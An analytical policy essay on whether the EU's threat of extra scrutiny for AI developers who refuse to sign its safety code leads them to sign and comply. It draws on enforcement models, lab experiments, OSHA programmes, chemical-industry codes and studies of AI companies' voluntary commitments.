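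Friesen's version of the model gives a company in group 2 some chance of release after an inspection that finds a violation, as well as after a clean one. If the two chances are equal, good conduct no longer helps the company escape, so the regulator loses its leverage and the company goes back to comparing this period's compliance cost with this period's expected fine. A code that releases every company that signs, whatever it does afterwards, has the same effect. The threat of closer scrutiny still pushes companies to sign, but it gives them no extra reason to comply once they have signed.

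Signing also puts a company in the lightly inspected group, where Harrington expected cheating. In his model, companies with medium compliance costs comply while the regulator watches them closely and stop when it watches them less. A company that would comply only when watched would therefore have good reason to sign and then do as little as it could.

Some related schemes reward actions that are harder to fake. In *The Harrington Paradox Squared* (2015), Coria and Zhang model a regulator that considers whether a company has adopted cleaner technology as well as its compliance record. They find that this encourages adoption and strengthens deterrence. Stafford's *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (2008) finds that companies do more to audit themselves, fix violations and disclose them when they are rewarded with gentler enforcement later. An AI developer that installed better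 security for its model weights, or reported an evaluation it had botched, would give the AI Office more information than a signature does.

In Harrington's model, an inspection costs a compliant company nothing. But Gray and Shadbegian (2005), who studied paper mills, note that dealing with enforcement is itself costly, which gives companies another reason to want to be in the cooperative group. Answering the AI Office's requests is also costly, so the prospect of receiving them gives both careful and careless companies a reason to sign.

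### An illustrative company

Suppose following the code would cost a company €12m a year more than it would spend as a holdout. Each inquiry, meaning a request for information or for access to a model, costs it €5m in staff time, lawyers and disruption. Signatories face one inquiry a year and holdouts face four. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Signing spares the company three inquiries a year, which saves it €15m. Following the code costs €12m, so the company is €3m better off than if it had refused. At this stage the threat seems to have worked.

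But after signing, the company can still save the €12m by not following the code. Suppose the AI Office has a 10% chance of discovering this in any year, and discovery would cost the company €60m in fines, lost business and embarrassment. The expected loss is €6m, half of what the company saves.

| The company's choice | Cost of following the code | Cost of inquiries | Expected loss from discovery | Total per year |
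|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign | 0 | €20m | 0 | €20m |
| Sign and follow the code | €12m | €5m | 0 | €17m |
| Sign and shirk | 0 | €5m | €6m | €11m |

Shirking stops paying once the chance of discovery exceeds 0.2, because 0.2 multiplied by €60m is €12m. Doubling the number of inquiries that holdouts face would make refusing to sign far more expensive, but it wouldn't change a signatory's choice between following the code and shirking. The decision to sign depends on how much more scrutiny holdouts face than signatories, while safety effort after signing depends on how well the AI Office checks signatories.

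Getting companies to sign and getting them to follow the code can also conflict, since lighter scrutiny is the reward for signing. If each inquiry has a 0.1 chance of uncovering a shirker, three inquiries a year would raise a signatory's chance of being caught to about 0.27, enough to make shirking unprofitable. But if holdouts still faced only four inquiries, signing would spare a company just one, saving it €5m, which is too little to make signing and following the code worthwhile. To achieve both aims, the AI Office would have to send holdouts about six inquiries a year.

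The regulator could instead make its one inquiry more thorough, or look further back. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a tax experiment by Alm and colleagues in which some auditors who caught a cheat then examined earlier years, while others examined later years. People complied less when auditors examined later years, because they could cheat until they were audited and then behave until the extra audits ended. Pollution inspectors usually can't check last year's emissions, but the AI Office is better placed to look back because the AI Act requires providers to keep documentation of how they trained and tested their models.

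Expelling shirkers from the lightly watched group would partly restore Harrington's scheme. In the example, expulsion would be a weak punishment, because a company treated as a holdout would pay €20m a year, only €3m more than an honest signatory. If holdouts faced eleven inquiries instead of four, expulsion would cost €38m a year, or €152m over four years before discounting. Even without a fine, a 10% chance of that would outweigh the €12m saved by shirking. So a large enough gap in scrutiny could increase safety effort, but only if the AI Office catches some shirkers and doesn't let them escape by signing again.

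### When inquiries are limited

The example assumed a fixed gap between signatories and holdouts. A regulator with limited staff cannot guarantee that gap, because the number of inquiries left for each holdout depends on how many other companies have signed. Suppose there are 30 companies and the AI Office can make 60 inquiries a year. It makes one inquiry to each signatory and divides the rest equally among the holdouts.

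If *n* companies have signed, each holdout faces (60 − *n*)/(30 − *n*) inquiries and each signatory faces one, so the gap is 30/(30 − *n*). At €5m per inquiry, the next company gains from signing and following the code only if the gap is at least 2.4 inquiries.

| Companies that have signed | Inquiries per holdout | Gap | Value of signing to the next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | €5m |
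| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | €7.5m |
| 18 | 3.5 | 2.5 | €12.5m |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | €15m |
| 25 | 7 | 6 | €30m |

Signing therefore saves a company money once about 18 companies have signed. If none has signed, the first to do so would spend €12m to save €5m, so none will. If 20 have signed, the remaining ten will each want to join, and each one that joins increases the pressure on the rest. The same threat from the same regulator can lead to no companies signing or to all 30 signing, and both outcomes are stable.

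Some companies would sign even without the threat of closer scrutiny, because they already do most of what the code requires and have little to lose by signing. Each one that signs leaves the regulator with more inquiries to direct at the companies that refuse. This might be one reason for a regulator to announce a long list of signatories on the first day.

Poor checking makes it easier to reach the tipping point. A company that plans to sign and shirk expects to lose €6m rather than spend €12m, so signing becomes worthwhile once about five others have signed. A regulator that judged its code by the number of signatories might therefore wrongly conclude that it was doing better by checking less.

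The number of inquiries a holdout can reasonably face is also limited. If 29 companies had signed, the formula would give the last holdout 31 inquiries a year, which the AI Office could hardly justify by a need for information. A cap of four per holdout would still make signing worthwhile in this example. With a cap of three, the gap could never exceed two inquiries, worth €10m, and no company that intended to follow the code would sign merely to avoid the extra inquiries.

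Once the threat of closer scrutiny has led every company to sign, the AI Office has 30 inquiries to spare, and it may be most useful to direct most of them at the signatories. It could use 27 on signatories and keep three in reserve for any company that withdrew. Signatories would then face nearly two inquiries each, and the chance of catching a shirker would rise to about 0.18, just below the level at which shirking stops being worthwhile.

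### Laboratory tests

Experiments can test Harrington's reasoning because the experimenter sees every violation, including those an inspector would miss. *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared three schemes: Harrington's, Friesen's random transfers, and ordinary random audits of everyone. Participants chose between neutrally labelled options, so the words "comply" and "violate" could not influence them. The experiment showed a trade-off between high compliance and few inspections. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's scheme, participants complied 12% of the time in the lightly watched group and 75% in the closely watched one.

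Cason and Gangadharan focused on Harrington's scheme and varied the cost of compliance and the chance of release. They recruited 114 Purdue University undergraduates, who earned between $6.75 and $15.25 depending on their choices. Each student made 61 decisions across seven versions of the game, with the inspection rates and fines given earlier. After every round, the same version had a 90% chance of continuing, which gave students a reason to consider later rounds.

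In the lightly watched group, the students violated between 73% and 93% of the time in the six versions where violating was the most profitable choice. Their behaviour in the closely watched group is a better test of leverage.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release after a clean inspection | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0% | 18% |
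| 100 | 0.1 | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 0.9 | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 0.1 | 100% | 81% |

The students responded to the incentives roughly as Harrington expected, but much less sharply. Leverage should matter in the version in the fourth row, where complying cost 200 and the expected fine was only 150, and most students did comply. A better chance of release also reduced violations when complying cost 375, although violating was still more profitable, so leverage seems to have some effect even where it should have none.

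Cason and Gangadharan explain the results by supposing that people usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes, and do so less often when mistakes are expensive. They also considered whether the students were averse to risk, but found no sign of it. The mistakes suggest that companies deciding whether to sign a safety code would not follow the thresholds in the example above exactly. Some would sign before the eighteenth signature, and some would refuse after it. A regulator that set the gap only slightly above the break-even point would probably get fewer signatures than it expected.

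The effect on conduct can be modest even in the version where leverage should matter most. Students in that version violated in about 70% of their decisions across both groups, almost exactly what the theory predicts. Good behaviour in the watched group did not carry over to the other group.

Companies have lawyers and compliance departments, so they might calculate more carefully than students playing for a few dollars. But the students knew the inspection rates, the fines and the chance of release, whereas the Commission has told AI developers only that refusing to sign may bring more requests. The students also couldn't escape close inspection by making a promise. These experiments support the idea that people will comply to get out of a closely watched group, but they didn't test what people do when they can get out by signing.

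### Numbers that only evidence can supply

Whether the threat makes companies sign depends on how many extra inquiries holdouts face and how much each one costs. Companies that have answered formal requests should know the cost, but they have a reason to exaggerate it. The number of inquiries is easier to establish, at least in principle, because the AI Office could publish it separately for signatories and holdouts. Data from voluntary programmes can also help. Innes and Sam (2008) connect Harrington's theory with participation in 33/50, an American programme for reducing toxic releases.

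Safety effort is harder to measure, because nobody records the violations that inspectors miss. Field studies of paper mills and petroleum storage sites have found patterns consistent with Harrington's model, but Cason and Gangadharan warn that such studies lack compliance data for uninspected companies. Much of Cohen's thesis deals with a similar problem in workplace safety, where few recorded violations may mean either that companies comply or that inspectors miss violations. The AI Office would have the same problem if it inspected signatories lightly and found nothing wrong. Inspecting a random sample of signatories thoroughly would help it distinguish compliance from missed violations.

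## Do companies sign when refusing brings an inspection?

The closest precedent for the EU's threat comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects American workplaces. In the 1990s it let employers with many injuries choose between joining a cooperative safety programme and facing an inspection. Nearly all joined, first in Maine and later in a national version of the programme.

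### The Maine pilot

OSHA's Maine office had won awards within the agency for finding the most violations and imposing the most fines. Yet *Maine Top 200*, a case study by Linden (1997), reports that the state's rate of workplace injury and illness in 1990 was 63% above the national rate. Inspecting one large employer could take six to nine inspectors three months on site, and writing the report could take another three months. When inspectors returned years later, they saw little improvement.

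In 1993 the office tried a different approach with the 200 employers that had the most workers' compensation claims in 1991, including paper mills, hospitals, nursing homes and the retailer L.L. Bean. They made up about 1% of Maine's businesses but employed 30% of its workforce. An employer that joined had to inspect its own premises, write a plan within 30 days, fix the hazards within a year and report to OSHA every quarter. OSHA would not fine it for violations as long as it was making a good-faith effort to correct them. An employer that declined would go on a "primary inspection list" and get frequent, rigorous inspections.

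Linden reports that 198 of the 200 companies joined and that 190 remained in the autumn of 1995, after some had merged and others had failed to meet the requirements. OSHA (1997) counts 184 participants in its performance report for the 1996 financial year. Take-up was above 90% by any of these counts.

In the first two years, employees of the participating companies found 180,390 hazards, and the companies fixed about 70% of them. In the previous eight years, OSHA's inspectors had found 34,000 violations in the whole state. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since a worker may list a hazard that an inspector wouldn't cite, but the companies clearly looked hard. Teams at one S.D. Warren paper mill found 18,000 violations, 300 of them potentially life-threatening. OSHA made 447 follow-up inspections and concluded that only three companies had failed to carry out their plans.

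Participants' compensation claims also dropped by 47.3%, compared with 27% for all Maine employers. OSHA found that the average rate of injuries causing lost or restricted workdays fell by 30% among companies that completed the programme, from 11.25 per 100 full-time workers in 1991 to 7.86 in 1996.

### Why the injury figures are weak evidence

The pilot had no control group, because OSHA did not choose participants at random from a larger pool and almost nobody refused. The statewide fall of 27% in claims is a poor comparison because it includes the participants, who accounted for about 45% of the state's injuries. If they had a similar share of claims, everyone else's claims fell by only about 10%. That makes the participants look better, but they might have improved faster than other employers even without the programme.

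Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told Congress that a workplace's injury rate usually declines soon after a spike, whether or not an inspector visits. OSHA chose the Maine companies by their number of claims in 1991, so some were probably on the list because 1991 had been an unusually bad year. This effect may be smaller in Maine than elsewhere, because choosing by number of claims favoured large employers, whose totals should fluctuate proportionately less than those of small ones.

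The timing also makes the programme's effect uncertain. About two-thirds of the decline had already happened by 1993, the year the programme began, when the average rate was 8.93. From 1993 to 1996 the rate fell by only 12%. OSHA measured from 1991 because it had contacted the companies during 1992 and thought they had probably started making changes then. It may be right, since companies can respond to a threat before a programme formally starts. But the same pattern would appear if 1991 had been an unusually bad year and the later years were ordinary.

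OSHA's figures also cover only the 100 companies that completed the programme, and they rely on data those companies supplied. Injuries were falling nationally as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1998) found declines between 1990 and 1996 in 18 of the 20 high-hazard industries it examined.

These flaws affect what the pilot can show about safety, but not what it can show about whether companies sign, because the number that joined doesn't depend on the injury data.

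### The national programme

President Clinton announced in 1995 that OSHA would extend the Maine approach nationwide. The agency's guidance for local versions, OSHA (1996), called them "enforcement based" but said they offered employers a choice. Progress was slow. ISHN's *OSHA gears up for a national targeting program* reports that employers in Colorado and Missouri opposed the programmes proposed there, while union leaders doubted that OSHA could monitor voluntary improvements.

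The directive that OSHA (1997) issued on 25 November 1997 created the national Cooperative Compliance Program. OSHA had surveyed about 80,000 workplaces in manufacturing and 14 other industries, and calculated an injury rate for each:

rate = (injuries and illnesses causing lost or restricted workdays × 200,000) / total hours worked.

Two hundred thousand hours is roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. The programme's threshold was a rate of 7.0, about twice the national average of 3.6. In OSHA's worked example, a workplace with 22 cases in 645,089 hours had a rate of 6.8, one case short of exceeding the threshold.

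OSHA first put every workplace with a rate of 7.0 or more on its primary inspection list. Workplaces with a rate of 28 or more had to stay there, as did those with a rate of 20 or more and a serious record, such as wilful or repeated violations. The others could join the programme and move to a list with a lower chance of inspection.

| List | Who was on it | Chance of inspection over two years |
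|---|---|---|
| Primary | Employers that refused, and those with the worst records | Certain |
| Secondary | Participants | At most 30% |
| Tertiary | Participants with 100 or fewer workers that also used state safety consultants | At most 10% |

OSHA would use a table of random numbers to pick which participants to inspect. It could still visit any of them after a death or a complaint.

To join, an employer signed and returned a notice. The employer promised to find and correct hazards, to set up or improve a comprehensive safety programme, to involve workers in both, and to send OSHA its injury figures each year. It also promised to work towards a significant reduction in injuries, but OSHA set no numerical target and did not ask to see a written plan. Participants that OSHA did inspect could expect a shorter visit and lower penalties if they had worked diligently. OSHA would also not cite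 them for most minor violations that they corrected on the spot.

An employer could withdraw at any time, but it would then go back on the primary list. OSHA could also return an employer to the list for breaking its promises. These rules and the random inspections made signing and doing nothing riskier than it would be under a code that rewards the signature alone. Employers also could not avoid the choice by not reporting their injuries, because OSHA planned to check the records of every workplace that had not answered its survey.

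### What employers chose

*DOL defends partnership program in court* (1999) reports that OSHA invited about 12,000 employers to join a programme and that more than 10,000, or 87%, accepted. They had until 30 January 1998 to decide. FDA's *Maine Top 200*, a longer version of Linden's case study, recounts that a federal appeals court suspended the programme on 17 February and later struck it down. OSHA had promised not to inspect any participant before 4 May, so the programme stopped before inspections of participants could begin.

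The 87% therefore measures how employers responded to a threat that the national programme had not yet carried out. The AI companies that signed the EU code in the summer of 2025 were in a similar position.

Employers' reasons for accepting are harder to know, because an employer that disliked the programme would still have accepted if it disliked inspections more. *DOL defends partnership program in court* reports that most employers greeted the programme with enthusiasm, and some surely did. About 1,600 employers did not join even though OSHA had told them an inspection would follow. Some may have thought an inspection would find little wrong, and others may not have replied.

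OSHA's threat was credible partly because so many employers accepted. If all 12,000 had refused, OSHA would have had to carry out 12,000 full inspections within two years. When the court suspended the programme, the agency's head wrote in OSHA's *Job Safety & Health Quarterly* (1998) that the interim plan would limit it to "the 3,300 workplaces we can inspect". Because only 1,600 employers refused, OSHA could plausibly inspect them all. This resembles the tipping point described earlier, since each acceptance left more inspectors for the employers that refused.

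### When an inspection is only possible

OSHA later tested a weaker threat that is closer to the Commission's. In 2011 it used a lottery to decide which of 7,888 workplaces with high injury rates would receive a warning letter. In the letter, OSHA told employers that their rates were high and that it might inspect them. It also recommended, among other things, a free, confidential safety consultation, which state agencies or universities provide separately from OSHA's inspectors. *Evaluation of the OSHA On-site Consultation Program (OSC)* (Juras, Honnef and colleagues, 2015) compared the 7,048 workplaces that got the letter with the 840 that did not.

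Among workplaces with fewer than 250 employees, 10.6% of those that got the letter asked for a consultation within a year, compared with 8.8% of those that didn't. That is a rise of about a fifth from a low base. The rise is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time if the letter had no effect. Juras and colleagues found no effect on larger workplaces, which the letter did not encourage to apply.

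The lottery provides a measure of what employers would have done anyway, which the Maine pilot and the national programme both lacked. But it cannot isolate the effect of fear of inspection, because the letter also advertised the consultations and may have been how some employers first learned of their poor record. Some employers may have asked for a consultation only to delay an inspection, since OSHA generally defers routine inspections while a consultation is in progress.

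Asking for a consultation is also more demanding than returning a form, because a consultant visits the site and the employer must correct every serious hazard the consultant finds. Some employers wrongly believe that a consultation makes an inspection more likely. These differences explain part of the gap between 10.6% and 87%, but the gap is so wide that the certainty of inspection in the national programme is probably a large part of the reason.

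### Comparing the EU code

OSHA had a list of the employers it had invited, but any provider of a general-purpose AI model can sign the EU code, so the code's take-up rate depends on which companies one counts. Nine of eleven well-known developers from North America and Europe, or 82%, have signed the whole code, which is close to OSHA's 87%. The nine are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Of the other two, xAI has signed one chapter and Meta has not signed. Adding Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are not on the list of signatories, lowers the share to 64%, well below OSHA's.

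Even if the figures matched exactly, the threats behind them would be very different. An American employer could work out what joining OSHA's programme was worth. If an inspection would cost it $50,000 in time, repairs and fines, joining reduced the expected cost from $50,000 to at most $15,000. An AI company has to guess how much signing would lower its chance of a costly inquiry. If it thinks that refusing would raise that chance from 30% to 50%, its expected saving from signing is a fifth of the cost of an inquiry, compared with at least 70% of the cost of an inspection for the employer. But an inquiry into an AI model could be far more expensive than a factory inspection, so even a small change in the odds might matter.

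The number of companies also matters. A participant in OSHA's programme was one of more than 10,000 and had a good chance of never seeing an inspector. A leading AI developer can't expect the AI Office to overlook it whether or not it signs, so signing may do less to reduce scrutiny. But its refusal is much more conspicuous. The press named Meta when it refused, while most of the 1,600 American employers that stayed out probably attracted no attention. With so few companies, one more refusal among the eleven would lower the take-up of the whole code by nine points.

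The most important difference may be that OSHA had each employer's injury record, while the AI Office has no comparable record for AI developers. The employers OSHA invited had reason to think an inspector would find something. In the 1996 financial year, its planned inspections found significant hazards at nearly half of the workplaces visited and more than 60% of those in manufacturing. OSHA could also say that employers who refused had "no change in their status", because their injuries had put them on the list before it made any offer. A company confident in its safeguards has less to fear from extra questions than a factory with twice the usual number of injuries has from an inspector.

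Most of these differences make the EU's threat look weaker than OSHA's. If the leading Western developers have still signed at a similar rate, they probably had other reasons for signing.

### Other reasons to sign

Employers had other reasons to join OSHA's programme. OSHA offered them technical help, and claimed in its invitation that participants in an earlier programme in Mississippi had cut their compensation claims by as much as 55%. It also wrote to the unions at the invited workplaces, so a manager who refused might have had to explain the decision to the workforce.

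AI companies may value legal certainty most, and it would be useful to them even if the AI Office sent as many requests to signatories as to companies that refused to sign. Business customers may prefer a supplier that has signed, particularly if they need its documentation for their own products. Reputation also seems to matter, since the companies made earlier pledges that no one enforced.

The list of signatories cannot show whether legal certainty, another benefit or fear was decisive, because the Commission offered all the benefits and made the threat at the same time. Asking the companies might not help much, since few would want to say that they signed under pressure.

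Comparing sign-ups for a threatening scheme and a purely voluntary one can mislead when the two are open to different employers. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program recognises workplaces with good safety systems, and Levine notes that it admits only those with injury rates below their industry's average. Most of the employers that OSHA threatened in 1997 under the Cooperative Compliance Program could probably not have joined the voluntary programme. It had only 413 federal sites in the spring of 1998, while more than 10,000 employers had accepted the Cooperative Compliance Program within about two months. That gap may therefore not support the view, which Rappaport (2001) attributes in *OSHA Reform* to advocates of strict enforcement, that few employers will volunteer if the agency never uses its powers.

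A better test would vary only the threat, as OSHA's lottery nearly did, but the Commission could hardly run a lottery among a few dozen AI companies. The refusals offer some evidence instead. xAI faced the same warning about all three chapters of the code but signed only one, so its objections to the other two must have outweighed whatever extra scrutiny it expected. Meta made the same judgement about the whole code and signed none of it.

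None of the prominent holdouts had signed by September 2026, although the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. If fear of extra requests were the main reason to sign, some of them should have signed as August approached. They may, however, have been waiting to see whether the extra requests would come.

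## Do companies that sign under pressure become safer?

Sceptics can accept every figure from OSHA's programmes and still think the threat of inspection does nothing for safety. If refusing to sign brings an inspection, nearly every company will sign to avoid one, whether or not it changes its practices. Researchers call signing a commitment without changing practice to match it *symbolic adoption*. The companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to fear from an inspection, so the threat gives them the strongest reason to sign. A regulator that then scrutinises signatories less would be relaxing its oversight of the companies that most need it.

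In studies of American factories, companies with poor records joined voluntary programmes, often more readily than others. They then improved in some programmes but not in others, and the difference seems to depend on whether a regulator can check what they promised and keeps watching them. There is much less evidence on AI companies, and the best of it concerns promises they made without any threat.

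### What a regulator can learn from a signature

A signature is useful evidence about a company only if careful companies are much more likely to sign than careless ones. This is quite plausible when there is no threat, because a careful developer already does most of what a safety code requires, while a careless one must either change its practice or risk embarrassment if someone finds out that it hasn't. A threat of closer scrutiny gives both a reason to sign, which narrows the difference in how likely they are to do so.

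In this invented example, a regulator supervises 100 companies, half careful and half careless, and cannot tell which is which.

| | Careful companies that sign | Careless companies that sign | Share of signatories that are careful | Share of holdouts that are careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 80% |
| Threat of closer scrutiny | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 52% | 71% |

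Four in five signatories are careful when there is no threat, so the regulator has some reason to trust them. The threat lowers that share to about half, which is what the regulator would have guessed before anyone signed. The regulator has also promised lighter scrutiny to 45 careless companies instead of 10. As the threat gets more companies to sign, the regulator has less reason to watch signatories less closely.

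Defenders of the threat can reply that a signature is useful even if it doesn't distinguish good companies from bad ones, because the code is supposed to improve companies after they sign. This is a fair reply, but the case for the threat then depends entirely on whether companies keep the commitments they signed.

### Responsible Care

The best-known code that nobody enforced came from the American chemical industry. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, public opinion turned against the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Their content was not obviously trivial. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), the codes had much in common with the accident-prevention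 rules that Congress later wrote into the Clean Air Act.

But the codes set no targets for emissions. A company could arguably meet the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

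King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same industry.

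Members of the association were dirtier than comparable companies. This is weak evidence that polluters joined for protection, because most of the members in 1990 had presumably belonged to the association before it had a code. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, because they knew what they were signing. They were also dirtier than the companies that stayed out, although the link was weaker. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies gain most from membership because it works as a kind of insurance, letting a member argue after an accident that it was following accepted practice.

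Members also cleaned up no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved slightly more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and relatively few did. The evidence that membership slowed companies down is therefore weak, but King and Lenox found no sign with either method that it sped them up.

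King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of cutting emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. When they measured individual plants instead of whole companies, members did speed up, but only about half as much as non-members. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to the companies that had not joined. If they are right, non-members improved because people were watching them, and members had less reason to improve.

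A more charitable explanation is that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have improved in ways the emissions data missed, such as emergency planning. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members made progress too.

The industry later tightened the programme. It replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox had argued for such outside verification.

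Defenders of the EU code also point to an industry code that seems to have worked. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect, and once ordered a shutdown. This is the defenders' best answer to Responsible Care, because the EU code also has a regulator behind it, but its strength depends on how willing the AI Office is to check signatories.

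### 33/50

Defenders have stronger evidence from the 33/50 programme. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 (13%) joined. Members had to file a plan, and more than 82% included specific targets, but the EPA could not enforce them. The EPA also said that companies that declined would receive "no special scrutiny" and that those that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement.

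Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, suspected that the EPA rewarded members anyway. They studied just over 300 manufacturing companies with 1,257 plants between 1989 and 1995. About 42% of the companies that joined had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10% of those that did not. Joiners were also much bigger, which explains part of the difference. After adjusting for size and many other factors, they estimate that a recent enforcement action raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

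Inspectors did then ease off. The share of years in which members' plants had at least one inspection fell from 32% before the programme to 30% afterwards, while for other companies it rose from 25% to 28%. With adjustments, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced the number of inspections at a plant by 37% and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. So the EPA seems to have reduced its scrutiny of members while officially denying it. But inspectors still visited members' plants at least as often as other companies', because they had visited them more often before the programme.

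Innes and Sam estimate that joining cut members' emissions by more than 45% of their 1990 level, whereas sceptics would expect little from weak performers that joined and then got fewer inspections. Between 70% and 85% of that cut came in 1992, the first full year, before the drop in inspections began in 1993. Members may have worked hard until inspectors relaxed and then made less effort, but the estimates show no sign that they had reversed their cuts by 1995.

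Between 1988 and 1990, companies that later joined cut their releases by 18.5%, while other companies cut theirs by 35.5%. These figures don't support some critics' suspicion that companies joined because they had already made the cuts, since anything done after 1988 counted towards the target.

The size of the effect is less certain. Khanna and Damon had earlier put it below 19%, and Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that it disappeared after accounting for changes over time that affected everybody. Innes and Sam also account for such changes and still get their large estimate. Because companies chose whether to join, any estimate depends on a statistical model of what members would have done otherwise, and reasonable models evidently give different results. Researchers also disagree about whether companies had a specific incentive to join. In a later study of individual plants, Vidovic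 and Khanna (2011) treat 33/50 as offering none, while Innes and Sam think lighter inspection was the incentive.

If the effect was real, the design of the promise probably helped. Members of 33/50 gave the regulator a plan for reducing chemical releases, which it could check every year in the Toxics Release Inventory. Members of Responsible Care promised their trade association to follow good management practices, then assessed their own compliance. The EU code falls somewhere between the two. Signatories of the safety chapter send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but it has no annual figure for how dangerous a company's models are.

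### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under the EPA's audit policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Because a facility could make this commitment without changing how it operated, Short and Toffel looked for the conditions under which facilities that made it went on to improve their compliance practices and results.

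Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were closely watching both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to do so.

The finding about surveillance suggests a weakness in the Commission's offer. The Commission rewards companies for signing largely by scrutinising them less, but heavy scrutiny seems to make companies keep such commitments. The part about competitors gives more support to the threat. A developer that fears losing customers to a rival has more reason to keep its word if it knows that the AI Office is questioning the rival too. Close scrutiny of Meta might therefore make OpenAI or Google more willing to follow the code. But most of the leading Western developers have signed, so a signatory's competitors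 are mainly other signatories, which the Commission has also offered lighter scrutiny.

The finding about threats is the most direct evidence for the sceptics. A threat might weaken follow-through by changing a manager's motives. A manager who signs to avoid a penalty has already got what they wanted, and may be less likely than a volunteer to come to treat the commitment as the company's own. Short and Toffel favour this kind of explanation. However, regulators may tend to threaten facilities they already distrust, and those might have followed through less anyway. Short and Toffel report the effect of a poor record separately, which makes this less likely, but inspectors often know things about a plant that aren't in its official record.

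It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the EU. The Commission has warned of more questions, not sanctions, and it addressed the warning to the whole industry instead of singling out companies in trouble. This milder warning may do less harm to a company's motives, but it is still explicit. The results for 33/50, where the EPA rewarded members without saying so, are at least consistent with unspoken pressure working better. I would not conclude that the AI Office should copy the EPA, which denied what it was doing, but it could put less emphasis on the consequences of refusing and more on how it will check every company.

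Sceptics can also point to the finding about companies with poor records, because threats and promises of leniency attract those companies. Maine is a partial counterexample, since nearly all the employers that joined under OSHA's threat carried out their plans. But OSHA made more than two follow-up inspections per company on average, so Maine suggests that frequent inspections can make up for any harm done by an explicit threat.

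Some American programmes have dealt with weak performers by keeping them out. Toffel and Short note that members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program, for example, are exempt from routine inspections. Companies qualify through their injury record as well as their promise. The EPA's later Performance Track programme was more open about its rewards than 33/50. Innes and Sam note that it offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. The EU code has no entry test like OSHA's, so a company with poor safeguards can sign on the same terms as one with excellent ones.

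### What AI companies did after promising the White House

The White House commitments of 2023 show what AI companies do when they sign without a threat and nobody checks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point on a question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

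The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best on promises that served their own interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, for example, which also helps to sell the models. They did much worse on protecting model weights (the files someone would need to steal to run a model), where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments.

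These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has some reason to keep the details private. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct went against the commitment.

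Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the results can't show whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean the companies with the least to change signed first.

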